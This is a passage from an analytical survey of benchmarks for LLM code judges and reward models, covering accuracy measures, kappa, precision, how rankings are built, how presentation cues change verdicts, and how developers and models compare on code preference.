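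The paper and its appendix do not explain how the second measure counts pairs on which the judge changes its answer, but we can work it out from the scores. With 500 pairs, 55.60 per cent is 278 correct answers, and 278 is 68.14 per cent of 408. So Sonnet 4 was right in both orders on 278 pairs, wrong in both on 130, and inconsistent or without a valid answer on 92. The overall accuracy counts those 92 as wrong. If they received half credit, as in CodeJudgeBench, the overall accuracy would be 64.8 per cent.

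The two measures have different chance levels. A judge that guesses at random, separately for each order, is right in both orders on 25 per cent of the pairs, wrong in both on 25 per cent and inconsistent on 50 per cent. It therefore scores 50 per cent on consistent accuracy but 25 per cent overall. A judge that always picks the first candidate scores zero overall, and its consistent accuracy is undefined because it has no consistent pairs. A reward model that gives each program a random but fixed score is unaffected by the order, so it scores 50 per cent on both measures.

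An overall accuracy below 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a judge is worse than guessing. The measures also rank the judges differently:

| Judge, code completions | Right in both orders | Wrong in both | Inconsistent or invalid | Overall | Half credit | Consistent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 278 | 130 | 92 | 55.6% | 64.8% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 205 | 107 | 188 | 41.0% | 59.8% | 65.7% |
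| GRM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 304 | 196 | 0 | 60.8% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 148 | 128 | 224 | 29.6% | 52.0% | 53.6% |

GRM-Gemma-2B, a small reward model, has the best overall accuracy because it cannot be inconsistent. Sonnet 4 is better on the other two measures. Each judge's consistent accuracy is measured on a different set of pairs, and DeepSeek-R1's leaves out 188 pairs that were probably among the hardest for it.

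Half credit is the best single measure for comparing judges, because anyone can remove the effect of order by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and tossing a coin when the answers differ. Overall accuracy suits a user who will accept only answers that stay the same in both orders.

Mittal and colleagues' headline result is that the best judges are only 6 to 18 per cent above chance. This is based on consistent accuracy, which is 56.1 per cent for edits, 67.4 for chat and 68.1 for completions. But they use overall accuracy to compare the judges with engineers. In chat, the engineers are 12.4 points ahead of the best overall accuracy and only 2.6 points ahead of the best consistent accuracy. Overall accuracy penalises the judges for changing their answers after a swap, but the paper describes no such test for the engineers.

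### Cohen's kappa

Different benchmarks have different chance levels, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. Cohen's kappa, which Weyssow and colleagues used to check CodeUltraFeedback's scores, adjusts for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement between the judge and the labels, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. We get p_e by multiplying the judge's share of each answer by the labels' share of that answer and adding up the results. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

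Suppose that half the labels are A and half are B, and that the judge answers A in a share q of the pairs. Then

p_e = 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5

whatever q is, and so

κ = (p_o − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2p_o − 1

With two balanced labels, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 65 per cent gives a kappa of 0.30, and 80 per cent gives 0.60. Kappa then adds no information beyond accuracy, though its lower value can make the same result look worse.

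Kappa is more useful when a benchmark has three answers. The best judge on BigCodeReward, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, reached 66.2 per cent accuracy when Zhuo and colleagues also showed it the programs' output. If the three labels were equally common, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) would be one third and kappa would be 0.49. A judge would need about 75 per cent accuracy on two balanced labels to get the same kappa.

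Kappa can also show when agreement comes mostly from chance. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of tool-using agents, the judge model Prometheus-2 gave exactly the same verdict as each of the other judges 42 to 52 per cent of the time, but its kappa with them was only 0.01 to 0.07.

On the other hand, kappa can make a good judge look useless if nearly all the labels are the same. In TRACE's completion data, the developer always preferred the second candidate. If a judge picks the second candidate in 90 per cent of those pairs, its accuracy is 90 per cent. But p_e is also 0.9, because every label is "second", so kappa is 0. If the researchers had shuffled the candidates so that half the labels were "first", a judge with the same accuracy would have had a kappa of 0.8. "First" and "second" are only positions on the screen, so a benchmark builder should balance them before calculating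 kappa.

The usual verbal scale for kappa can also mislead. *AgentJudgeBench* describes 0.2 to 0.4 as "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 as "moderate" and 0.6 or more as "substantial", but whether a score is good depends on how well people agree on the same task. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of judges that score single answers, the average kappa between two human annotators was 0.80. Developers choosing between two working programs would probably agree much less, and a judge should not have to agree with them more than they agree with one another.

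Correlation cannot replace kappa for scores, because a judge that gives every program one point less than people do has a perfect correlation with them even though the scores never match. In *Judge's Verdict*, 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human scores, but only 27 of them also passed the test based on kappa.

### How precise a score is

A benchmark's pairs are a sample of all the pairs it could have contained, so a judge's score would have been somewhat different with other pairs of the same kind. For n independent pairs and an accuracy of p, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

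1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

CodePrefBench's developer set has 145 pairs, so a judge with 70 per cent accuracy has a margin of about 7.5 percentage points either way. Mistral Large 2 scores highest, at 71.7 per cent, with an interval from about 64 to 79 per cent. The next six general-purpose models all score within that range. Liu and colleagues report that Mistral Large 2 outperforms Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best proprietary model, by 7.7 per cent. This is a relative difference, equivalent to 5 percentage points, or seven or eight pairs.

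When two judges have assessed the same pairs, a reader can compare them more precisely by looking only at the pairs that exactly one of them got right. Mistral Large 2 was right on 104 of the 145 pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 94. Suppose there were 40 pairs that only one of them got right, with Mistral right on 25 and Claude on 15. Equally good judges would produce a split at least this uneven about 15 per cent of the time. If there were only 20 such pairs, the split would be 15 to 5, and equally good judges would produce one at least that uneven only about 4 per cent of the time. The same scores can therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence that Mistral is better, and a reader needs the judges' answers on individual pairs to tell which.

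The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same problem may not be. CodePrefBench's 352 speed pairs come from only 121 exercises. For a judge with 80 per cent accuracy, the margin is 4.2 points if all the pairs are independent. If the judge always got either all or none of an exercise's pairs right, there would in effect be only 121 pairs and the margin would be about 7 points. The actual margin is between these two figures. CodeJudgeBench is also affected, because its 2,103 code generation pairs come from at most 1,055 problems.

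A benchmark builder can allow for this with a clustered bootstrap, which involves drawing problems at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original benchmark. A problem drawn twice counts twice, with all its pairs. The builder recalculates the accuracy, repeats this about a thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. Drawing individual pairs instead would give too narrow a range. Showing each pair in both orders doesn't double the sample, because it is still the same pair.

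The human reference scores in TRACE are especially imprecise, because the engineers reviewed only 30 pairs from each setting. The 95 per cent intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, are:

| Setting | Engineers matched the user | 95% interval | Best judge, overall | Best judge, consistent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 25 of 30 | 66% to 93% | 60.8% | 68.1% |
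| Edits | 20 of 30 | 49% to 81% | 47.0% | 56.1% |
| Chat | 21 of 30 | 52% to 83% | 57.6% | 67.4% |

All three intervals include the best judge's consistent accuracy. The engineers may well be better than the judges, but 30 pairs are too few to show by how much, or whether they are better in every setting.

### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

Many people use judges to rank models rather than to choose between individual programs. A judge can agree well with single labels but badly with rankings, or the reverse. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on search engines, treats the two kinds of agreement as separate tests of a judge.

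Leaderboards often turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula. Reward models use it to compare the scores of two programs, but here each model i has a single strength, β_i, for all tasks:

P(i beats j) = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

The ranking orders the models by the strengths that best fit all the results. Zhuo and colleagues use this method for BigCodeArena's votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side. They call the fitted strengths Elo ratings, but the original Elo method updates the ratings after every game, so the order of the games matters, as *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) points out. Fitting all the results at once removes this dependence on order. However, a single strength per model cannot represent the cycles that pairwise verdicts sometimes contain.

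#### Why a mediocre judge can rank well

Suppose that model X writes the better program for 60 per cent of prompts and model Y for the other 40 per cent. A judge is right 65 per cent of the time, whichever model wrote the better program. It will then choose X in

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53 per cent

of the comparisons. The judge understates X's lead, but X still comes out ahead. The difference between the two Bradley–Terry strengths shrinks from 0.41 to 0.12 without changing sign.

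However, the ranking needs more data with this judge. If its verdicts were perfect, about 65 comparisons would give X a 95 per cent chance of coming out ahead, but with its actual verdicts it would take about 750. The extra comparisons are usually affordable, since a model's verdict costs much less than a developer's.

This works only if the judge's errors affect both models equally. Now suppose that the judge likes Y's style. It is right on only 50 per cent of the prompts where X's program is better, but on 87.5 per cent of those where Y's is better:

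| Judge | Right when X is better | Right when Y is better | Pair accuracy | Comparisons won by X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 65% | 65% | 65% | 53% |
| Biased towards Y | 50% | 87.5% | 65% | 35% |

Both judges have the same pair accuracy, but the second ranks the models in the wrong order. More comparisons would not correct the order, and the bootstrap intervals that leaderboards print beside their ratings would not reveal the error, because they measure only random variation.

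#### Five recent judges

Han and Kim tested how reliable rankings are in practice, using 4,000 votes on single-turn conversations with nine chatbots. The votes come from the same public collection as TRACE's chat pairs, but most are not about code. Before collecting the judges' verdicts, they registered a prediction that agreement on single votes would be low but the rankings would still match well.

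They measured how well two rankings match with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine chatbots make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.889 means that 34 pairs are in the same order and two are reversed. Kappa and the judges' tie rates also allow an estimate of each judge's pair accuracy, if we give half credit for ties and assume that the users chose the first and second answers equally often:

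| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Estimated pair accuracy | Kendall's tau | Model pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 67% | 0.889 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 66% | 0.889 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 62% | 0.667 | 6 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 61% | 0.667 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 53% | 0.167 | 15 of 36 |

The first two judges had mediocre pair accuracy but produced a good ranking. But the median tau was 0.667, below the 0.8 that the researchers had predicted, so low agreement on single votes can be harmful. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite matched the users better than the two larger Claude models did. Han and Kim point out that a better match means a judge's preferences are closer to those of the people who voted, not necessarily that its verdicts are more correct.

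With only nine chatbots, random errors could also have produced rankings as poor as these, but other results suggest that bias played a part. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite favoured chatbots from their own company more than the users did, while GPT-6 Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts a judge needed to identify the users' preferred chatbot reliably in the 23 chatbot pairs where users had a clear preference. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts in 22 of these pairs, whereas it took 50 or more of the users' own votes in eight of them. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed in 16 pairs, Opus 5.5 in eight and Sonnet 5.5 in six.

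A judge that often disagrees with users needs fewer verdicts than they do, probably because each label is one person's vote. If a judge reliably prefers what most users would prefer, it disagrees with every user who has unusual taste, which lowers its pair accuracy but not the quality of its ranking. The same could apply to BigCodeReward and TRACE, whose labels are also single votes.

Checking a ranking with a second judge was of limited help. Haiku 4.5 and Flash-Lite each picked the wrong chatbot in one of the 23 pairs, the same one, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. Requiring Haiku 4.5 and Luna to agree gave a conclusion for only eight pairs, and seven of those conclusions were right.

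#### Testing for the right use

A judge can rank systems well and still be poor at single decisions. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a baseline that assumes search results are irrelevant. Its agreement with the human labels was worse than chance, but its ranking of search engines had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking based on those labels. A judge like that would be useless for choosing the best of ten programs. Ranking also gets harder when the models are close in quality, and *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* leaves open whether LLM judges can detect small differences between strong systems.

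A developer who wants a judge for picking programs should therefore look at its pair accuracy. For a leaderboard, it matters more that the judge is equally accurate whichever model wrote the better program. CodeJudgeBench's same-model pairs can't test this, but users of BigCodeReward could calculate a judge's accuracy separately for the pairs that each of its ten models won.

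## How the presentation of the code changes the verdict

Removing the comments, leaving out the criterion, adding a screenshot or rewording the question may change a judge's verdict even when both programs stay the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) concludes that a judge is a model together with its prompt. With code, the explanation around the program and the program's output also matter, so an accuracy score describes a judge only under the conditions of the test.

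### Comments and explanations

Models often surround their code with comments and explanations. Two teams tested whether judges do better with this text or without it, and their results seem to conflict.

Liu and colleagues tested two of their CodeFavor models, both trained on code without comments. When they put the comments back into CodePrefBench, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0 to 59.1 per cent for the model based on Mistral Nemo, and from 59.5 to 53.3 per cent for the one based on Mistral 7B. Accuracy on speed and security changed by less than 2 points. The lack of comments in the training data may have caused the drop, so the team also trained versions on code with comments. The Nemo version scored even lower on correctness, at 52.1 per cent. The 7B version reached 60.5 per cent, slightly more than without comments, but its accuracy on security fell from 91.8 to 79.2 per cent.

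Jiang and colleagues gave 12 judges the same CodeJudgeBench pairs in three forms. Average accuracy was 71.4 per cent with the full answer, 70.3 per cent with only the code and its comments, and 69.3 per cent with the comments removed. Ten judges did best with the full answer. The exceptions were the two strongest judges. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best with code and comments, and Claude-4-Sonnet did best with code without comments.

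The benefit of the surrounding text comes almost entirely from pairs by Gemini-2.5-Pro, where the full answer raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 65.4 per cent. It made no difference on pairs by Gemini-2.5-Flash, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet typically wrote only code, so there was little surrounding text to include.

The results may conflict partly because the judges work differently. Based on their scores, the two CodeFavor models are probably the classifier versions, which answer "A" or "B" without writing any analysis. Most of Jiang and colleagues' judges reason at length before choosing, so they have a chance to check what a comment claims.

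The two benchmarks also differ in who wrote the programs. In CodePrefBench's correctness set, people wrote the correct programs and a model wrote the wrong ones. If models comment more than people do, restoring the comments mainly makes the wrong program look better. CodeJudgeBench doesn't have this imbalance, because the same model wrote both programs in a pair.

The text can also either help a judge check the code or merely persuade it that the code is good. If a comment says that a loop skips the first item, a judge can more easily notice that it doesn't, but a comment saying that the function handles every edge case gives the judge nothing specific to check. Neither team tested the same judges on both benchmarks, with and without comments. Doing so would show which of these explanations matters most.

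Judges also accept bad code for reasons other than persuasive text. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) describes a judge that accepted programs with invalid syntax, although its prompt included a reference solution. The judge read the full answers, but the text outside the code did not explain the judge's mistakes. Only 216 samples in one group and 137 in the other had such text.

### Edits that leave the program's behaviour intact

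A more direct test is to add misleading text to a program and see whether the verdict changes. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong human solution per problem. They removed all comments, then made one of six kinds of edit that did not change the program's behaviour. Six models judged each program on its own as correct or incorrect.

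The simplest edit was to add a comment reading "correct code" at the top. On Python programs, this made GPT-4o more lenient but no better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The share of correct solutions it accepted rose from 84.7 to 92.2 per cent, and the share of wrong ones it accepted rose from 36.9 to 49.0 per cent.

These figures allow an estimate of what the comment would do to a pair, though Moon and colleagues did not test pairs. If a pair counts as half right when both programs get the same verdict, pair accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct programs and on wrong ones:

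| Judge, Python programs | No comment | Comment on both | On the correct program only | On the wrong program only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 72% | 78% | 68% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 72% | 70% | 76% | 66% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 72% | 74% | 82% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66% | 71% | 83% | 54% |

A comment on only one program changes Llama-3.1-70B's result from 66 per cent to 83 or 54, depending on which program has it, while comments on both largely cancel out. A benchmark is therefore most at risk when such comments appear more often on programs with one label than the other, and the same is true of other provenance cues.

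False descriptions had the largest effect on GPT-4o. When comments described a different task from the one the program performed, the model's accuracy on correct Java programs fell from 86.5 to 59.8 per cent. Renaming variables had a smaller effect. Replacing every variable name with 24 random letters made Gemini-2.0-Flash accept more Python programs, both correct and wrong, even though the change would presumably make them harder for a human to follow. Adding eight unused functions raised Gemini's acceptance rate for wrong programs from 36.5 to 53.4 per cent.

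Moon and colleagues also told Gemini-2.0-Flash to write test cases before judging. Its average shift on wrong programs fell from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but its accuracy on the unedited programs also fell, from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent.

Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4 changed its verdict on 21 per cent of Java functions and 36 per cent of Python functions after edits such as renaming variables or adding useless code. They used only correct functions that GPT-4 had already approved. If some of those approvals were right by chance, GPT-4 might also have changed a few verdicts when judging the unedited code again.

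These judges are old, but stronger models may also be affected. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) renamed variables and made other harmless changes in CruxEval, a set of short programs whose behaviour a model has to work out. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.2 to about 76.4 per cent after either kind of change. Gemini 3 Pro had done equally well on the originals but was much less affected. GPT-5.2 may have memorised some of the originals. If so, a judge could score higher on a well-known benchmark than on the same code with new names.

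### Stating the criterion

CodePrefBench normally names the quality that the judge should compare. To measure how much this helps, Liu and colleagues replaced the specific criterion with a general one, then with none:

| Model and criterion | Correctness | Speed | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, specific | 63.0% | 68.8% | 95.2% |
| Mistral Nemo, general | 61.4% | 70.2% | 92.3% |
| Mistral Nemo, none | 64.8% | 64.5% | 82.6% |
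| Mistral 7B, specific | 59.5% | 69.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral 7B, general | 58.2% | 65.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 55.0% | 60.8% | 73.9% |

The loss from omitting the criterion is largest for security, at 12.6 and 17.9 points. People who ask for a program want it to work, so a judge can guess that correctness matters. It has less reason to guess that the answer depends on which hash function the program uses. If the prompt doesn't mention security, a judge that picks the more readable program isn't clearly mistaken, even if the security label counts that choice as wrong.

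A general criterion recovered most of the loss for these two models. For the Themis reward models, Paul and colleagues found that naming the one relevant criterion worked much better than listing all five, which gave only a marginal gain over a model trained without criterion prompts.

Judges do seem to respond to what a criterion means. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) tested this on 398 pairs of general answers by changing one criterion to favour a chosen answer. By the end of its reasoning, the judge's log-odds had shifted by 4.58 on average, enough to move it from 50 to 99 per cent confidence. Merely rewording the prompt had a much smaller effect.

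A judge may not follow a criterion that conflicts with its own preference. *Omni-Reward* (2025) first recorded judges' preferences without a criterion, on tasks that mostly did not involve code. When the label went against that preference, accuracy with the criterion was 26.3 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5 points lower for Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Some of those items were probably harder, since the judge had already disagreed with the label before it was given the criterion.

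### Rewording the question

A judge may change its answer after a rewording purely by chance, as it may when the candidates are swapped. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge gives the same answer under two wordings with how often it does so when the same wording is repeated. Across 25 judges and 880 general items, rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, and on two of them the loss passed a threshold for practical importance. Larger models in the same family were not reliably more stable.

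*The Coin Flip Judge?* asked each of two judges ten questions, repeating each question 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. In five of the 20 combinations of judge and question, the judge's most frequent answer changed with the prompt. Repeating the questions reduces the effect of randomness, but ten questions are too few to estimate how common such changes are.

For *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues left CodeJudgeBench's pairs alone and added a short note about the candidates to the prompt. One note described the first candidate as confident and constructive and the second as hesitant. The note always praised or described the same position, so it favoured the correct program in one order and the wrong one in the other. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code generation:

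| Note about the first candidate | Correct program first | Correct program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |
| Refined version of a draft | 86.9% | 16.8% | 51.9% |
| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

The averages hardly differ, although the notes determined most of the verdicts. The notes' effect cancels out only because each note stays in place when the candidates are swapped. In ordinary use, a claim such as "refined version" would move with its program, so testing both orders would not expose the problem. Qwen3-4B judged more accurately and was less influenced by the notes. The "refined" note raised its accuracy from 67.5 to 76.7 per cent when the correct program came first, and lowered it from 75.4 to 65.5 per cent when that program came second.

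The paper also reports large effects for a GPT judge, but those figures are not usable. All 33 of its overall changes from baseline match Qwen3-4B's to the hundredth of a percentage point. Separate measurements of two models would not produce this, so the table probably contains an error.

### Showing what the program does

The people whose votes supplied BigCodeReward's labels had run both programs. Zhuo and colleagues tested 15 judges, first with the code alone and then with the execution results as well, which could include text output, error logs and screenshots. A tie was also an allowed verdict, so random guessing would score about 33 per cent.

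| Judge | Code only | With execution results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3% | 64.5% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| InternVL3-38B | 55.9% | 48.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Thirteen of the 15 improved. The gains were often largest for diagrams, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 56.4 to 76.5 per cent. A screenshot clearly shows whether two boxes in a diagram overlap, which is hard to tell from the source code.

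InternVL3-78B fell from fifth place to fourteenth. Zhuo and colleagues describe such drops as instability with mixed text and images, and the results by topic support this. InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell from 60.0 to 42.9 per cent on web pages and from 65.5 to 45.0 per cent on creative coding, but rose from 50.7 to 54.5 per cent on problem solving, where the output is more likely to be text. InternVL3-38B showed the same pattern. The images therefore seem to cause the difficulty, and a benchmark that tested these models only with screenshots would understate how well they judge code.

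### Scoring programs or comparing them

When Jiang and colleagues asked ten judges to score each program separately from one to five, between 36.7 and 60.4 per cent of the pairs tied. They point out that the judge has nothing to compare a program with, and that a program is either correct or not, so a judge has little reason to use the middle of the scale.

A judge that in effect only passes or fails each program will produce many ties, even if it is fairly good. GPT-4o accepted 84.7 per cent of Moon and colleagues' correct Python programs and 36.9 per cent of the wrong ones. A judge with these rates might give five points to each program it accepts and one point to each it rejects. If its verdicts on the correct and the wrong program in a pair were independent, it would accept both in 31 per cent of pairs and reject both in 10 per cent, so 41 per cent would tie. If the same judge compared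 two plausible programs directly, it could still pick out the one that looks more doubtful.

Fewer ties do not necessarily mean more accurate scores. R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B gave the fewest ties, but it scored the correct program higher in 32.5 per cent of pairs and the wrong one higher in 30.8 per cent. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored the wrong program higher in 31.5 per cent of pairs and the correct one higher in only 21.1 per cent. Both models did much better when they compared the programs directly, choosing the correct one in 71.6 and 67.1 per cent of pairs respectively.

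### Comparing one criterion at a time

Breaking a judgement into criteria might seem a good way to make it more careful. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, show that on BigCodeReward it helps only if the judge compares the programs on each criterion. Their method works like this:

1. A model reads the request, both programs and any execution results, and writes a list of criteria for this particular pair.
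2. The judge decides for each criterion whether A is better, B is better, they tie, or the evidence is insufficient.
3. The model splits each tied criterion into at most two narrower ones, and the judge compares the programs on those.
4. The judge repeats every comparison with the programs in the opposite order, and the method drops any criterion on which the verdict changes.
5. The judge reads the remaining verdicts and makes an overall choice of A, B or tie.

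The models also receive written guidance about what voters tend to like. To produce it, Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the benchmark, about 950 pairs. A model guessed the reason for each vote, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then summarised where the judge's choices and reasons tended to differ from the voters'. Some of the guidance is general, and each topic, such as games or web design, also has its own.

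Li and colleagues added these parts one by one and tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the other 3,785 pairs:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One overall comparison | 60.4% |
| Criteria, with each program scored separately | 55.0% |
| Criteria, with the programs compared | 61.8% |
| Tied criteria split | 62.2% |
| General guidance added | 63.6% |
| Order-dependent verdicts dropped | 64.6% |
| Guidance for each topic added | 66.3% |

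Separate scoring made the judge worse than it was without criteria. Letting a judge make the final choice, instead of adding up the scores, did not fix this.

On BigCodeReward, the guidance probably contributes more than the criteria. With both kinds of guidance but no criteria, the original judge reached 64.4 per cent, which is 4.0 of the 5.9 points gained by the full method. The reverse was true on WebDevJudge, a different benchmark of web pages, where the method raised accuracy from 65.0 to 68.0 per cent without the guidance, and the guidance from BigCodeReward added only 0.7 points. Part of the gain on BigCodeReward may therefore come from knowing its voters' taste, which helps the judge predict their votes but doesn't necessarily make it better at judging code.

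Criteria that look sound can still lead to unsound reasons. In Li and colleagues' main example, a user asks for a C++ program that prints Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. The original judge chose program A for its simplicity, while CriterAlign chose B, partly for its coloured output, its handling of the grid's edges and the option to change the grid's size while the program runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither program has that last feature.

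B is the better program because A, as printed in the paper, gets three of Rule 30's eight cases wrong. Starting from one live cell, A draws a single diagonal line instead of Rule 30's spreading triangle. The handling of the edges makes no difference, because B's pattern never reaches them in its 20 generations. The paper doesn't mention A's error, and none of the five criteria in its summary identifies it. Anyone who knew what Rule 30 looks like would have noticed the mistake as soon as they ran A.

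### What to fix and what to report

A benchmark needs one standard version of its task, with the judge's prompt published word for word. The builder has to decide whether the judge sees comments, explanations and execution results, how the prompt states the criterion, and which answers the judge may give. These choices should match how the pairs were labelled. For example, the judge should see the programs' output if voters ran them, and the prompt should mention security if the label depends on it. Scores from a version without this information are also useful, but should be reported in a separate column.

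The standard version should also resemble the judge's intended use. A judge that will read complete answers from a coding assistant should be tested on complete answers, including any praise the assistant gives its own code. If a judge will see only patches, testing it with explanations included could make its score several points too high or too low.

Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's sensitivity to such cues next to its accuracy. A benchmark builder could measure this sensitivity on a few hundred pairs by separately removing the comments, rewording the prompt, renaming the variables, and adding "correct code" to the wrong program only. Asking the original question twice would show how many verdicts change without any edit. The report should give the number of changed verdicts as well as the new accuracy. If a reworded prompt corrects 30 verdicts in 300 and spoils another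 30, accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the verdicts changed.

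## Where tests, developers and models disagree

When a judge disagrees with the label, the judge may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or both candidates may be reasonable. CodePrefBench helps tell these cases apart because developers and models judged the same pairs and made different mistakes.

### Developers and models in 2024

Liu and colleagues took the majority verdict of three developers on each correctness, speed and security pair. The developers scored 84.9, 74.9 and 59.7 per cent, and the best model on each criterion scored 68.9, 81.2 and 99.5 per cent. Without the half points for undecided pairs, the results are:

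| Criterion | Judge | Right | Undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Developers | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Correctness | Llama-3.1-405B | 66.2% | 5.4% | 28.4% |
| Speed | Developers | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Speed | Mistral Large 2 | 80.9% | 0.6% | 18.5% |
| Security | Developers | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |
| Security | Mistral Large 2 | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% |

On correctness, Llama chose the buggy program five times as often as the developers did. On speed, the developers were wrong roughly as often as Mistral. Mistral had a 6.3-point advantage over them, but 5 of those points came from pairs on which the developers didn't decide.

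*Do LLMs Understand Code Preference?* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a workshop version of the paper, concludes that developers do worse than models on everything except correctness. The developers did score lower, but on security they mostly saw no difference between the programs and rarely preferred the one with the weakness. They may have lacked specialist knowledge, as the researchers suggest, or the analyser may have flagged harmless code.

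The developers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They reported very high confidence in 19 per cent of their security judgements and 11 per cent of their speed judgements, although they scored much better on speed. Correctness was easier to check because they could try the programs by hand, and judging it took them 6.8 minutes on average, compared with about 9 for security and speed.

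### Opposite mistakes

One correctness exercise asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. In simplified form, the candidates are:

```python
# Candidate A
def make_palindrome(s):
    for i in range(len(s)):
        if s[i:] == s[i:][::-1]:
            return s + s[:i][::-1]
    return s

# Candidate B
def make_palindrome(s):
    for i in range(len(s) - 1, -1, -1):
        if s[i:] == s[i:][::-1]:
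            return s + s[:i][::-1]
    return s
```

Both programs look for an ending that is already a palindrome, then append the letters before it in reverse. Given "cata", A searches from the left, finds "ata" and returns "catac". B searches from the right and always stops at the last letter, because a single letter is a palindrome. It returns "catatac", which is a palindrome but not the shortest one.

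The developers consistently chose A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V2.5 chose B. Claude's stated reason was that A starts at the beginning of the string and so might miss the longest palindromic ending, but starting there ensures that A finds it. DeepSeek predicted an index error when `i` is 0, although `s[0:]` is the whole string. Running both programs on "cata" would have shown which was correct.

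Another exercise involves splitting a string at spaces or commas and counting certain lower-case letters. All three developers overlooked the word "lower-case", which every model took into account. If the wrong program also counts capitals, it differs from the correct one only on text that contains capitals, so a few ordinary inputs might not have revealed the mistake.

According to Liu and colleagues, models in such cases tend to focus on one fragment or edge case and lose track of the whole function, whereas developers understand the whole function but overlook details. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of selected examples, and one of them fits it badly. In the pair where one program fails on an input of zero, the developers could not tell the programs apart, but Claude and DeepSeek also missed the problem and chose the wrong program.

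Developers can also agree on the wrong answer about security. In the pair of programs that run `ps`, all three developers preferred the one open to attack through the command shell. CodePrefBench's rule of keeping undisputed pairs in the developer set would have accepted the wrong answer here and in the lower-case exercise.

Mistral Large 2, the best judge of speed, also made simple mistakes. It preferred a program whose running time is proportional to n over one whose running time is proportional to the square root of n, because it judged the slower program "straightforward".

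### Newer judges

Models got much better at judging correctness in 2025, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became common. In Jiang and colleagues' CodeJudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.1 per cent over the three kinds of task and Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 79.9 per cent. The lowest-scoring of the 17 reasoning models averaged 62.6 per cent. All nine other models scored below 60 per cent, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 59.1.

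Training these models specifically to judge didn't improve their scores. The two versions of RM-R1 are DeepSeek R1-Distill models with this extra training. They scored 63.1 and 62.6 per cent, while the original models scored 64.7 and 67.7. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the training data for judges contains too little code.

Gemini scored 82.1 per cent on CodeJudgeBench, slightly below the developers' 84.9 per cent on CodePrefBench, but CodeJudgeBench is probably harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.8 per cent on CodePrefBench's correctness pairs, and a later version scored 58.3 per cent on CodeJudgeBench's code generation pairs. Reasoning models may therefore have caught up with developers on correctness, but nobody can be sure without a developers' score on the same pairs.

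Paul and colleagues found a different weakness in reward models. On Themis-CodeRewardBench, most existing ones did much worse on speed and security than on correctness:

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
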